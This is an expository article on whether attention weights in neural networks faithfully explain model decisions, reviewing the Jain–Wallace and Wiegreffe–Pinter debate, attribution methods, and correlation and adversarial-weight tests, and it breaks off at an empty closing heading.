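# Attention Weights as Explanations of a Model's Decisions

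## What attention weights are and what they are said to explain

Attention is a step in many neural networks that combines a set of items, such as words, regions of an image or stored facts, into a single vector by taking their weighted average. Attention weights are the numbers that set how much each item contributes to the average. They are never negative and sum to one. The network computes them for each input, and anyone with access to the network can read them. People therefore often use them to explain a decision, saying that the model gave its output because it attended to particular items. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether the weights accurately reflect what the output depended on.

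In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) present their agent, which plays *zork1*, a text adventure game controlled by typed commands. The agent keeps a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. In one scene, the agent is up a tree beside a bird's nest that contains a jewelled egg, and its graph includes (tree, in, forest) and (egg, is, interactable). The agent issues the command "take egg" and prints "egg is interactable" as its reason. A template produces this sentence from the fact that the agent attended to most. The researchers describe the attention mechanism as pointing to the facts that "most influenced the choice of actions".

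That may be so, but the agent also processes the game's own description of the scene, which mentions the egg and its jewels, and it may have learned in training to make that move at that spot regardless of what the graph contained. The stated reason is also weak, because the same fact would support opening the egg or throwing it. The fact certainly received a high weight, but that doesn't establish that it influenced the action. Understanding why requires knowing what the weights do.

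### From scores to a weighted average

An attention step starts from a query, a vector that represents the information needed at that point. In a translation system, the query might be the system's state just before it produces the next word. Each item supplies a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which goes into the average. In some systems, the same vector is both key and value. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) gives a general form of the calculation that covers text, images and graphs.

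A score function compares the query q with each key kᵢ and returns one number per item:

sᵢ = score(q, kᵢ)

A softmax turns the scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The output, or context vector, is the average of the values vᵢ under those weights:

c = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Two score functions are in common use. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced additive attention, which computes the score with a small neural network:

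score(q, k) = wᵀ tanh(W₁k + W₂q)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector w hold numbers that the network learns in training, and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used the scaled dot product instead, which is faster in practice. It multiplies query and key entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of d, the length of the two vectors:

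score(q, k) = q·k / √d

The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. At d = 64, the length Vaswani and colleagues used, undivided scores would have a standard deviation of 8. A softmax over scores that far apart puts nearly all the weight on one item, which leaves almost no gradient for training.

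Suppose three items receive scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Item | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the weight on A to 0.87. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight therefore shows how an item scored only relative to the other items. Even if all three items are useless for the task, their weights still sum to one, and one of them may well get 0.67.

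### What surrounds the attention step

In most networks, attention applies to hidden states, which are vectors that an encoder computes from the raw inputs, one for each position. Bahdanau and colleagues used a pair of recurrent networks as the encoder. These read a sentence word by word and update a memory as they go. One reads from left to right and the other from right to left, and the hidden state for a word joins the two memories at that word. Each hidden state therefore holds information about the whole sentence, with most of the detail about nearby words. A weight of 0.67 on the fifth position is a weight on the fifth hidden state, and it does not show how much of that vector came from the fifth word and how much from its neighbours.

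The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues proposed and which now underlies most large language models, replaces recurrent networks with attention for mixing information between positions. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, so each position has its own weights over the positions in that sequence. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own learned projections of the vectors, and the layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another learned matrix. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so from the second layer up, the weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. The original encoder had six layers of eight heads, which makes 48 sets of weights for every position. Anyone who wants to show "the" attention of such a model must pick a head and a layer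 or combine them in some way.

A residual connection adds a step's input to its output. For the attention step, the result is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the position's incoming vector, Sublayer(x) is the output of attention, and LayerNorm is a rescaling. The attention weights apply only inside Sublayer(x), so the added x bypasses them. A position can therefore give itself a weight near zero and still carry most of its earlier content forward.

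### How the weights came to count as reasons

Bahdanau and colleagues used attention to improve the translation of long sentences. Earlier neural systems packed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and quality fell as sentences grew. Attention let the system draw on different source words for each word it produced. Interpretability was a by-product. When Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, the grid looked like an alignment, the word-to-word matching already used by translation researchers. For the French *zone*, the weight fell on "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic", as French word order requires. They wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a hidden state in producing the next word, and that the alignments agreed well with intuition. At this stage, the case for reading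 the weights as importance was that they looked right in plots of four sentences.

Translation is a favourable setting for that kind of check, because most output words translate a particular source word and a bilingual reader can see whether the grid gives that word a high weight. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied the method to image captions, where the weights fall on regions of a picture. They presented it as a way to visualise what the model "sees", and used maps of the weights to investigate mistakes such as the caption "A woman holding a clock in her hand". They defined a weight as the relative importance to give to a location *in blending the image vectors together*, which describes the arithmetic exactly. The interpretation that spread afterwards tends to leave out the part about blending.

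By the end of 2016, using attention to explain models was familiar enough in language processing that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called it in passing "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They said this held at least for tasks that model an alignment between inputs and outputs, such as translation or summarisation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote the sentence as the commonly held view but leave out this limit. The limit was substantial because much of the later use was in classification, where a system reads an entire film review or hospital record and returns one label, and a label such as "negative" has no counterpart in the text for a reader to check it against. Jain and Wallace cite six papers from 2015 to 2018 that claim interpretability for attention, and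 add in a footnote that one of them had made the claim himself.

The older view persisted despite the dispute that followed. Brauwers and Frasincar still call each weight a "direct indication" of how important an item is relative to the others. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the debate, describes a vast literature from several research areas with too little communication between them, which may partly explain why the older view persisted.

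### What the claim asserts

Jain and Wallace describe the assumption that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the model's output. On this assumption, changing those inputs would have changed the output, while changing inputs with low weights would have had little effect.

Item A enters the average with a weight of 0.67 by construction, but the claim that the decision rested on item A is empirical and goes well beyond the formulas. The network's design allows this claim to be false in several ways. The hidden state for A may mostly carry information from other words. The information that determined the decision may have come through another head or through the residual connection. The layers after attention may also make little use of the average.

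Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which earlier work had often conflated. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model's output depended on. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge confidence in reasoning the model didn't use.

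Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot establish faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Nor can an explanation be shown to be faithful by the fact that users perform better with it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model works. By this standard, the alignment grids of 2014 passed only a test of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the warning to models that their makers describe as "inherently interpretable", using attention as the example, because that description is a claim that has to be verified.

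They also think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, than to seek a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation a person can understand is simpler than the model and must leave something out, so a critic who searches long enough will find an input on which it fails.

Jain and Wallace argued against attention as an explanation partly because very different weights could yield the same prediction. That counts against the original weights only if a good explanation has to rule out alternatives. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply that attention offers an explanation and was never supposed to be the only one. For example, if a review calls a film dull and also badly acted, and either remark would have been enough for the label "negative", an explanation that names only "dull" is incomplete but not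 false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore think that whether attention explains anything depends on what one wants from an explanation. If a plausible rationale is enough, the existence of a second rationale is no evidence against the first, and the way to judge either is to ask people. If one wants a faithful account of how the inputs led to the output, they accept that alternative weights matter, because when a model can produce widely different weights for the same prediction, an analysis of its attention has not captured how it gets from input to output. A plausible rationale is easier to provide, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know what the agent in *zork1* would do if its graph did not list the egg as interactable.

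### Gradient importance and leave-one-out

To test faithfulness, researchers need to compare the attention weights with another estimate of what the output depended on. Jain and Wallace used two attribution methods, which are procedures that score each input for its influence on the output.

Gradient importance measures how sharply the output y would respond to a very small change in an input. For the word at position t, one takes the derivative of the output with respect to the input entry that encodes the word, and ignores the sign:

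gₜ = |∂y / ∂xₜ|

Jain and Wallace compute this score while holding the attention weights fixed, so it measures a word's effect through the hidden states but not its effect through shifting attention weight between positions.

Leave-one-out deletes the word, runs the model again and measures how far the prediction moves. Here the network recomputes its attention weights for the shortened text, so the score includes the effect that the gradient version omits. Jain and Wallace measure the movement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities, taken over all the possible labels:

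Δₜ = ½ Σ |ŷ(x without word t) − ŷ(x)|

Suppose a model gives a review a 90% chance of being negative and a 10% chance of being positive. If deleting "dull" changes these to 60% and 40%, the score for "dull" is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

Li and colleagues had already scored words by deleting them, which they called erasure, but they tracked the probability of the *correct* label. A word then gets a negative score if the model does better without it. For example, one of their sentiment models improved on a favourable sentence about a film when the word "shame" was deleted. This is a good way to find the causes of errors. To assess faithfulness, it is better to measure the change in the model's own prediction because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, an explanation has to account for wrong decisions as well as right ones.

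Jain and Wallace concede that neither measure is sufficient for interpreting a network, but they use both because it is at least clear what each one means. Leave-one-out, for instance, works badly when evidence is redundant. In the review that calls the film dull and badly acted, deleting either remark may leave the label unchanged, so both remarks score close to zero even though the decision depended on the pair. When attention weights and leave-one-out scores disagree, either may be wrong.

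## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient importance and leave-one-out scores and found only weak agreement. They argued that attention weights are therefore not faithful, because a faithful importance score should agree with other sound ones. This argument depends on the other scores being sound and on the measure used reflecting agreement on the words that matter.

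### The 2019 experiment

Jain and Wallace trained models on twelve datasets. Seven were for classification. In two of these, the models judged film reviews as positive or negative, from single sentences (SST) or full reviews (IMDB). In the other five, they identified tweets that mention a bad reaction to a drug, told hockey posts from baseball posts, told business news from world news, and used hospital discharge summaries to detect diabetes or identify the type of anaemia. Four datasets were for question answering, one made up of CNN news articles and three from bAbI, a set of very simple stories in which the answer depends on one, two or three facts. In the last, SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

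Jain and Wallace used the same main design throughout. A bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network, encoded the text. One additive attention step averaged its hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. For comparison, they also trained networks with an averaging encoder, which computes each hidden state from a single word. They did not test transformers, so their results come from an earlier generation of models.

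To measure agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by the other score, and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Tau looks at every pair of words and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite orders and n words,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose attention ranks four words "dull", "film", "badly", "acted", while leave-one-out ranks them "dull", "badly", "acted", "film". The rankings agree on the order of four of the six word pairs and disagree on two, so Kendall's τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

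The table gives mean correlations with attention for eight of the datasets. A range covers the means for different labels.

| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
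| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all twelve datasets, the mean correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the averaging encoder. The attention weights for one negative film review suggested that the word "waste" had determined the model's prediction, but the correlation (tau) between attention and gradients for that review was only 0.29.

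Many of these weak correlations are statistically significant, mostly because the texts are long. The discharge summaries run to about 2,000 words, and the correlation was significant in every case. The correlation was about as strong in SST, where sentences average 19 words, but it was significant in just under 60% of cases. Poor models don't explain the weak agreement, because the recurrent model reached an accuracy of 1.0 on the one-fact bAbI task and the mean correlation between its attention weights and gradients was still 0.23.

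The comparison between encoders is the most informative part of the experiment. In the averaging encoder, each hidden state represents one word, so a weight on the state is a weight on that word. The recurrent encoder's hidden states combine information from several words, and Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem came from computing weights over these states and then displaying them over the original words. This suggests that the encoder affects agreement with other measures more than the attention step does.

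Averaging encoders were markedly worse at question answering, so the figure of 0.84 comes from a model that did its task badly. On classification, however, the two encoders performed comparably, and the gap between their correlations was still wide. The gradient comparison also has some agreement built into it, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed for this measure so that it would reflect the attention shown in the heatmap. In a classifier with an averaging encoder, that makes each word's gradient equal to its attention weight times a factor specific to the word. But the averaging encoder's correlations with leave-one-out, for which the network recomputes its weights, were also higher than the recurrent encoder's, by about 0.375 on average.

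### Disagreement among the other methods

Jain and Wallace conceded that neither gradients nor leave-one-out was ground truth, and that how strongly attention should correlate with them was subjective. They argued that attention correlated poorly with both measures, while the two measures correlated better with each other. On average, the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the correlation between attention and gradients. SNLI was the only exception in the first comparison. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who disputed much of the paper, accepted this part as a valid test.

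Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, asked whether newer attribution methods would pass the same test. They chose five:

- LIME hides random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the predictions that result.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline to the real input.
- DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activations with those for a reference input.
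- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are two ways of approximating SHAP, which divides the prediction among the inputs using a formula from game theory. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT.

They applied these to a recurrent model like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, using 500 test examples from each of five datasets. For DistilBERT they used attention rollout, which combines the weights from all the layers into one score per word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, gives the formula. For each layer, one averages the matrix of attention weights A with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and then multiplies the results together:

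R = [(A₁ + I)/2] × [(A₂ + I)/2] × … × [(A_L + I)/2]

The average correlations, leaving out pairs such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP that share most of their machinery, were as follows.

| Comparison | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| The other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The results for the recurrent model support Jain and Wallace, because the other methods agree with one another much better than attention agrees with any of them. The results for DistilBERT do not, because attention agrees with the other methods slightly better than they agree with one another. Neely and colleagues point out that anyone who used agreement as the test would have to conclude that at most one of the methods is close to right for the transformer.

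*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), by the same group, shows that agreement depends heavily on the task as well as the model. On the recurrent model, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlate at 0.87 for SST sentences and at 0.25 for SNLI. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are supposed to approximate the same quantity, correlate at 0.81 for SST on the recurrent model and at 0.04 on DistilBERT.

This disagreement between measures has two possible explanations. Neely and colleagues suggest that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together signal a contradiction, for example, there may be no answer to which of them is more important. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found widespread disagreement on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants. It raises the possibility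 that as models grow more complex, each method becomes more likely to give a false explanation, and that these false explanations differ from one another. Jain and Wallace's argument fails if either explanation is right. Attention could be faithful and still disagree with other rankings, either because they are also faithful or because they are false.

There is some evidence that the other methods can be unreliable. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2018 test in which Adebayo and colleagues made gradient-based maps for image classifiers, then repeated the procedure after randomising the network's parameters or training it on random labels. Most methods gave maps that looked much the same as before, and only two fully passed. Later work has shown that a method can fail this test on one task without being insensitive to the model in general. *Hidden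 Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compares gradients with the measured effect of disabling parts of a small transformer. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing sequences and 0.27 for sorting them, and in one training run it was negative. These results are for components of the network, and gradients for words may be more or less reliable.

When a test deletes words to measure their importance, the result can depend on what replaces them. *ICE* (2026) scores attention with a removal test on which randomly chosen words would score about 50%. For Llama-3.2 on a version of SNLI, attention scored 86.4% when the test deleted words and 42.6% when it replaced them with retrieved text. For a Qwen model on the same data, the two methods gave almost the same score (77.3% and 77.5%). Unless a study compares deletion with replacement, a poor match between attention and leave-one-out might come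 from the deletion.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are collinear (tend to vary together). In its test on DistilBERT, neighbouring words swapped places in the attention ranking 14.5% of the time between fine-tuned versions of the model. Adding random noise to the parameters raised this to 88%, but that is a much larger change than ordinary fine-tuning makes. The paper also acknowledges that its definition of a collinear group suits tables of data but does not apply neatly to positions in a sentence.

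Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge attention and instead check whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand. The first recommendation is better than the second, because a match with intuition is plausibility, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, cannot establish faithfulness. Across three language models, *ICE* found essentially no correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and its overlap with human rationales, with no coefficient larger than 0.04 in absolute value. Neely and colleagues' earlier recommendation to use a battery of diagnostic tests avoids this problem.

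### Noise among unimportant words

Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. The average IMDB review has 179 words, which makes 15,931 pairs. Suppose only ten words affect the prediction. Then 14,196 of the pairs, or 89%, consist of two irrelevant words. If two methods agreed perfectly on which ten words mattered and on their order, but ranked the rest at random, tau would be only about 0.11. The observed mean of 0.37 for IMDB is therefore compatible with either close or very poor agreement on the important words.

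Jain and Wallace acknowledged that noise among irrelevant words could lower the correlations between attention and other measures of importance, but they gave two replies. First, such noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, but it did not. Second, it should also have lowered the correlations for the averaging encoder, but those were high.

These replies show that noise cannot be the whole explanation, but they are less decisive than they look. Gradients and leave-one-out both depend on how the encoder passes along a word's information, so they may rank even the irrelevant words in a similar order. That would raise their tau without better agreement on the important words. The averaging encoder ties each word's effect to its weight, which also orders the irrelevant words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention might agree well with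 the other scores on only the top few words, but they saw no obvious way to decide how many words to count or how to correlate two lists that contain different words.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* colours the words of one SST sentence according to each method's scores for DistilBERT. The pictures look rather alike, and every method except Integrated Gradients highlights "technically", yet the average tau across the methods is 0.01. A user who wanted to know the main reason for the prediction would get nearly the same answer from most of them. Comparing only the top words doesn't always produce agreement, though, since *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* found that methods often disagreed about those too.

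### A mathematical comparison

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, chose a network simple enough for them to write each kind of explanation as a formula, and compared the formulas. The network classifies a text as positive or negative. It has one layer with several attention heads, and a final linear layer that multiplies each head's output by learned numbers and averages the results. It has no residual connections or further non-linear steps.

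With a single head, the output is

f = w·(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ)

Here w holds the numbers in the final layer, αₜ is the attention weight of word t, and vₜ is its value vector. A positive f means a positive review. The network multiplies the word's input vector eₜ by a matrix V to get vₜ, and by a matrix K to get the key. With several heads, the expressions below are averages over the heads.

The attention explanation uses only the weight αₜ. With several heads, one has to take the average or maximum of their weights, and the two can give quite different rankings.

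The gradient explanation starts from how f responds to a small change in eₜ:

∇ₜf = αₜ [Vᵀw + (w·(vₜ − c)/√d) Kᵀq]

where c is the context vector, q is the query and d is the length of the keys. A change in the word alters the output in two ways. It changes the value vector, which gives the term Vᵀw. It also changes the key, and so moves attention towards the word or away from it, which gives the other term. Moving attention only matters if the word's value differs from the average, hence vₜ − c. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed, which amounts to dropping that term.

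For LIME, Lopardo and colleagues derived an approximation that holds for long texts without repeated words:

βₜ ≈ (3/2) w·(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

LIME hides a word by replacing it with a placeholder, whose attention weight and value are α′ₜ and v′ₜ. The score therefore compares the word's contribution to the output with the placeholder's.

The attention weight appears in all three expressions, which is why the scores correlate at all. But an attention weight can't be negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. It also leaves out the final layer, so a word can receive a lot of attention even when w·vₜ is zero and vₜ contributes nothing to the prediction. In an example review, "popular" received the most attention, while every other method ranked a different word first. All of them marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and a version of the gradient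 multiplied by the input showed that it counted against the film.

The formulas also suggest that sound scores need not agree. Suppose "film" has a weight of 0.6 and "dull" a weight of 0.3, that w·v is 0.1 for "film" and −2 for "dull", and that the placeholder contributes nothing. LIME then gives "film" a score of 0.09 and "dull" a score of −0.9. Attention ranks "film" first, and so does the gradient with the weights held fixed, because Vᵀw is the same for every word in this network. Attention and gradient would have a tau of 1 here, yet both would rank "dull", which made the review negative, below "film", which hardly affected it. None of the scores is wrong, because they measure different things. Attention measures how much of a word's vector enters the average, the gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the word, and LIME measures what happens when a placeholder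 replaces the word.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods give more useful insight than attention weights do. For this network, their case is stronger than one based on a low correlation, because one can see exactly what the weights omit. It is uncertain how far this extends to deeper networks. They also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads on IMDB and compared LIME with the average attention in its first layer. On one negative review, the correlation was −0.424, and it rose to 0.672 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. This fits the idea that attention reflects the size of a word's effect but not its direction, though the result comes from a single review.

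### Results on transformers from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons on transformers have produced mixed results, and few are as systematic as the older ones. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports weak and inconsistent correlations, in a preliminary look at selected sentences, between raw attention weights and Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of inputs. In the main evaluation, scores that used attention alone did notably worse than SHAP and gradient methods. A score that combined gradients with the attention of the classification token, the position from which the model produces its answer, did about as well as SHAP. The researchers think that most other attention weights encode relations between words and do not directly indicate the output.

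*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared attention rollout, Integrated Gradients and SHAP on a DistilBERT model trained on SST. Rollout often highlighted punctuation, common function words and the classification token, while Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". This is weak evidence about faithfulness because the study reports no correlations and its judgements rest largely on whether the highlighted words look relevant to a person.

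Jain and Wallace (2019) left open whether the methods agree at the top of the ranking. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) compared rollout with a gradient-based method in transformers of different depths, trained on data with 72 variables. It compared both the full ranking and the top six variables, and agreement was clearest among the top variables. The researchers warn that this result describes their own data and training runs and is not evidence that the methods agree in general.

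*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses another measure of importance to learn how much each attention head should count in a score based on attention weights. This measure is the effect on the model's output of blocking attention to parts of the input. The method gives each head a coefficient, starting with equal coefficients, which amounts to averaging the heads. It then uses the measured effects to adjust the coefficients over 1,000 training steps.

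## Could different attention weights have produced the same decision?

Jain and Wallace's second argument against attention as an explanation does not depend on gradients or leave-one-out scores. They argued that if very different weights would have given the same output, the weights the model used cannot be the reason for its decision. Their example is the negative film review in which "waste" had a high attention weight. The model's output was 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found another set of weights that favoured the word "was", put it into the otherwise unchanged network, and got 0.01 again. Someone who saw only the second set would attribute the decision to "was". Jain and Wallace held that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting the attended words is misleading.

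### Measuring the two differences

The argument requires a small difference between the predictions and a large difference between the weights. Jain and Wallace measured the difference between predictions with total variation distance (TVD), as they had for leave-one-out. With two labels, TVD equals the change in either label's probability.

For weights, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of weights with the midpoint between them, m = (α + α′)/2:

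JSD(α, α′) = ½ Σ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σ α′ₜ ln(α′ₜ/mₜ)

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the weights are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no word has weight in both sets. Reversing the order of the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a divergence of 0.25.

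A high divergence does not always mean a different explanation, because this measure treats words as unrelated items. If all the weight moves from "badly" to "acted", the divergence is 0.69. Yet a reader would take both words as pointing to the same remark, and a recurrent encoder's hidden states for the two words share much of their content.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In the shuffling test, Jain and Wallace ran the encoder on a text and kept its hidden states and attention weights. They then randomly shuffled the weights across positions, computed the new weighted average of the hidden states, passed it through the final layer and measured how much the prediction changed. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change. The hidden states stayed the same, so any change in the prediction came from the weights.

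For the review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. Shuffling nearly equal weights would change little in any model, so the test is informative only for texts in which one word has a large weight. Jain and Wallace found many such texts with a small median change. A heatmap of these texts would highlight a few words, even though moving the weight to random words made little difference.

They also searched for more extreme alternatives, which they called adversarial attention. These are weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own while leaving its prediction almost unchanged. For k new sets of weights α⁽¹⁾ … α⁽ᵏ⁾ and the model's own weights α̂, they maximised

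Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + [1/(k(k − 1))] Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD ≤ ε for each set. The first sum moves every set away from the original weights. The second, taken over pairs of new sets, moves them away from one another so that the search finds varied alternatives. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are many possible answers and small changes in their probabilities add up. In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it. For each text, they reported the largest divergence among the sets that stayed within the tolerance.

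For many texts, this divergence was close to the maximum of 0.69. Very different weights were somewhat harder to find when the original weights were concentrated on one word, but the relationship was weak. Every dataset included texts in which one word had a high original weight, but very different weights gave effectively the same output.

The main exception was the diabetes dataset. When the model inferred from a discharge summary that the patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the adversarial search found only weights similar to the original ones. When it inferred that the patient did not have diabetes, very different weights gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are highly reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when the model doesn't attend to them. The test can therefore give opposite results for two labels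 in one dataset, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree and depends on the task and the input.

### Why different weights can give the same output

In Jain and Wallace's two-label classifiers, the final layer multiplies the averaged hidden state by a vector of learned numbers θ, and a logistic function σ turns the result into a probability. Because the multiplication is linear, one can apply it to each hidden state hₜ separately and average the results:

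ŷ = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ), where sₜ = θ·hₜ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each sₜ is the score that the model would pass to the logistic function if all the attention were on position t. The model's actual score is a weighted average of these, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. If every hidden state in a text scores between 2.00 and 2.05, the probability lies between 0.881 and 0.886, and changing the weights can move it by at most about 0.005. This is half the tolerance for classification, so the adversarial search could put all the weight on any word.

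Different attention weights could plausibly produce the same decision in a model with a recurrent encoder, because each hidden state can hold information about the whole text. Bastings and Filippova (2020) report in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that Mohankumar and colleagues found the hidden states of such encoders to be highly similar. If every hidden state already contains the decision, the encoder has in effect made it before the attention step, and the weights don't show which words the encoder used.

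The shape of the logistic function also allows the weights to vary when the model is confident. Wiegreffe and Pinter show one film review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", which the model scored above 0.998. A probability that high requires an average score above 6.2. The average could fall from 6.2 to about 4.4 before the probability dropped by 0.01.

Different weights can also give the same output when the scores are far apart. Suppose three hidden states score 4, 2 and 0. Putting all the weight on the second gives an average of 2, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. The two sets of weights don't overlap, so their divergence is 0.69, but both give a probability of 0.88. The weights still matter here, because putting all the weight on the third state would lower the probability to 0.5. An average IMDB review has 179 weights, which the model combines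 into a single number, so Wiegreffe and Pinter find it unsurprising that Jain and Wallace found alternatives.

The adversarial search can succeed when all the scores are nearly equal, so that the weights have almost no influence on the decision. It can also succeed when the weights influence the decision but high and low scores offset each other, so that other weights would have had the same effect. Shuffling is more informative if one weight is large, because moving that weight at random would usually change the average if the scores differed widely. The shuffling results are therefore better evidence that attention did not drive a decision, even though the adversarial examples are more striking.

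### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter first objected that the network computes attention weights with a component trained together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace disconnected this component and substituted weights that they chose separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights, and they acknowledge that these adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention mechanism.

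The strength of this objection depends on why the alternative weights produce the same output. If all the hidden states score between 2.00 and 2.05, every set of weights gives nearly the same output, so it doesn't matter whether the model could produce the adversarial ones. The objection is stronger if the scores differ and the search has found weights that happen to give the same weighted average as the originals.

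Their second objection was that one explanation need not exclude others. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this, and thought that a model should highlight all the plausible explanations, but they accepted that other people might be satisfied with a sufficient one. The objection works well when the alternative weights pick out other real evidence. It is harder to apply when they pick out "was", which is no reason to call a film bad. The hidden state for "was" may contain evidence from other words, and could then be a second basis for the decision, but highlighting the word itself would still mislead a reader.

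Researchers still cite both sides. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the second objection to defend attention weights over a legal case's sentences as a useful explanation, and also checks how predictions change without the most attended sentences. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, concludes from Jain and Wallace's results that observing one attention pattern does not prove the pattern was necessary.

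### Four tests of trained attention

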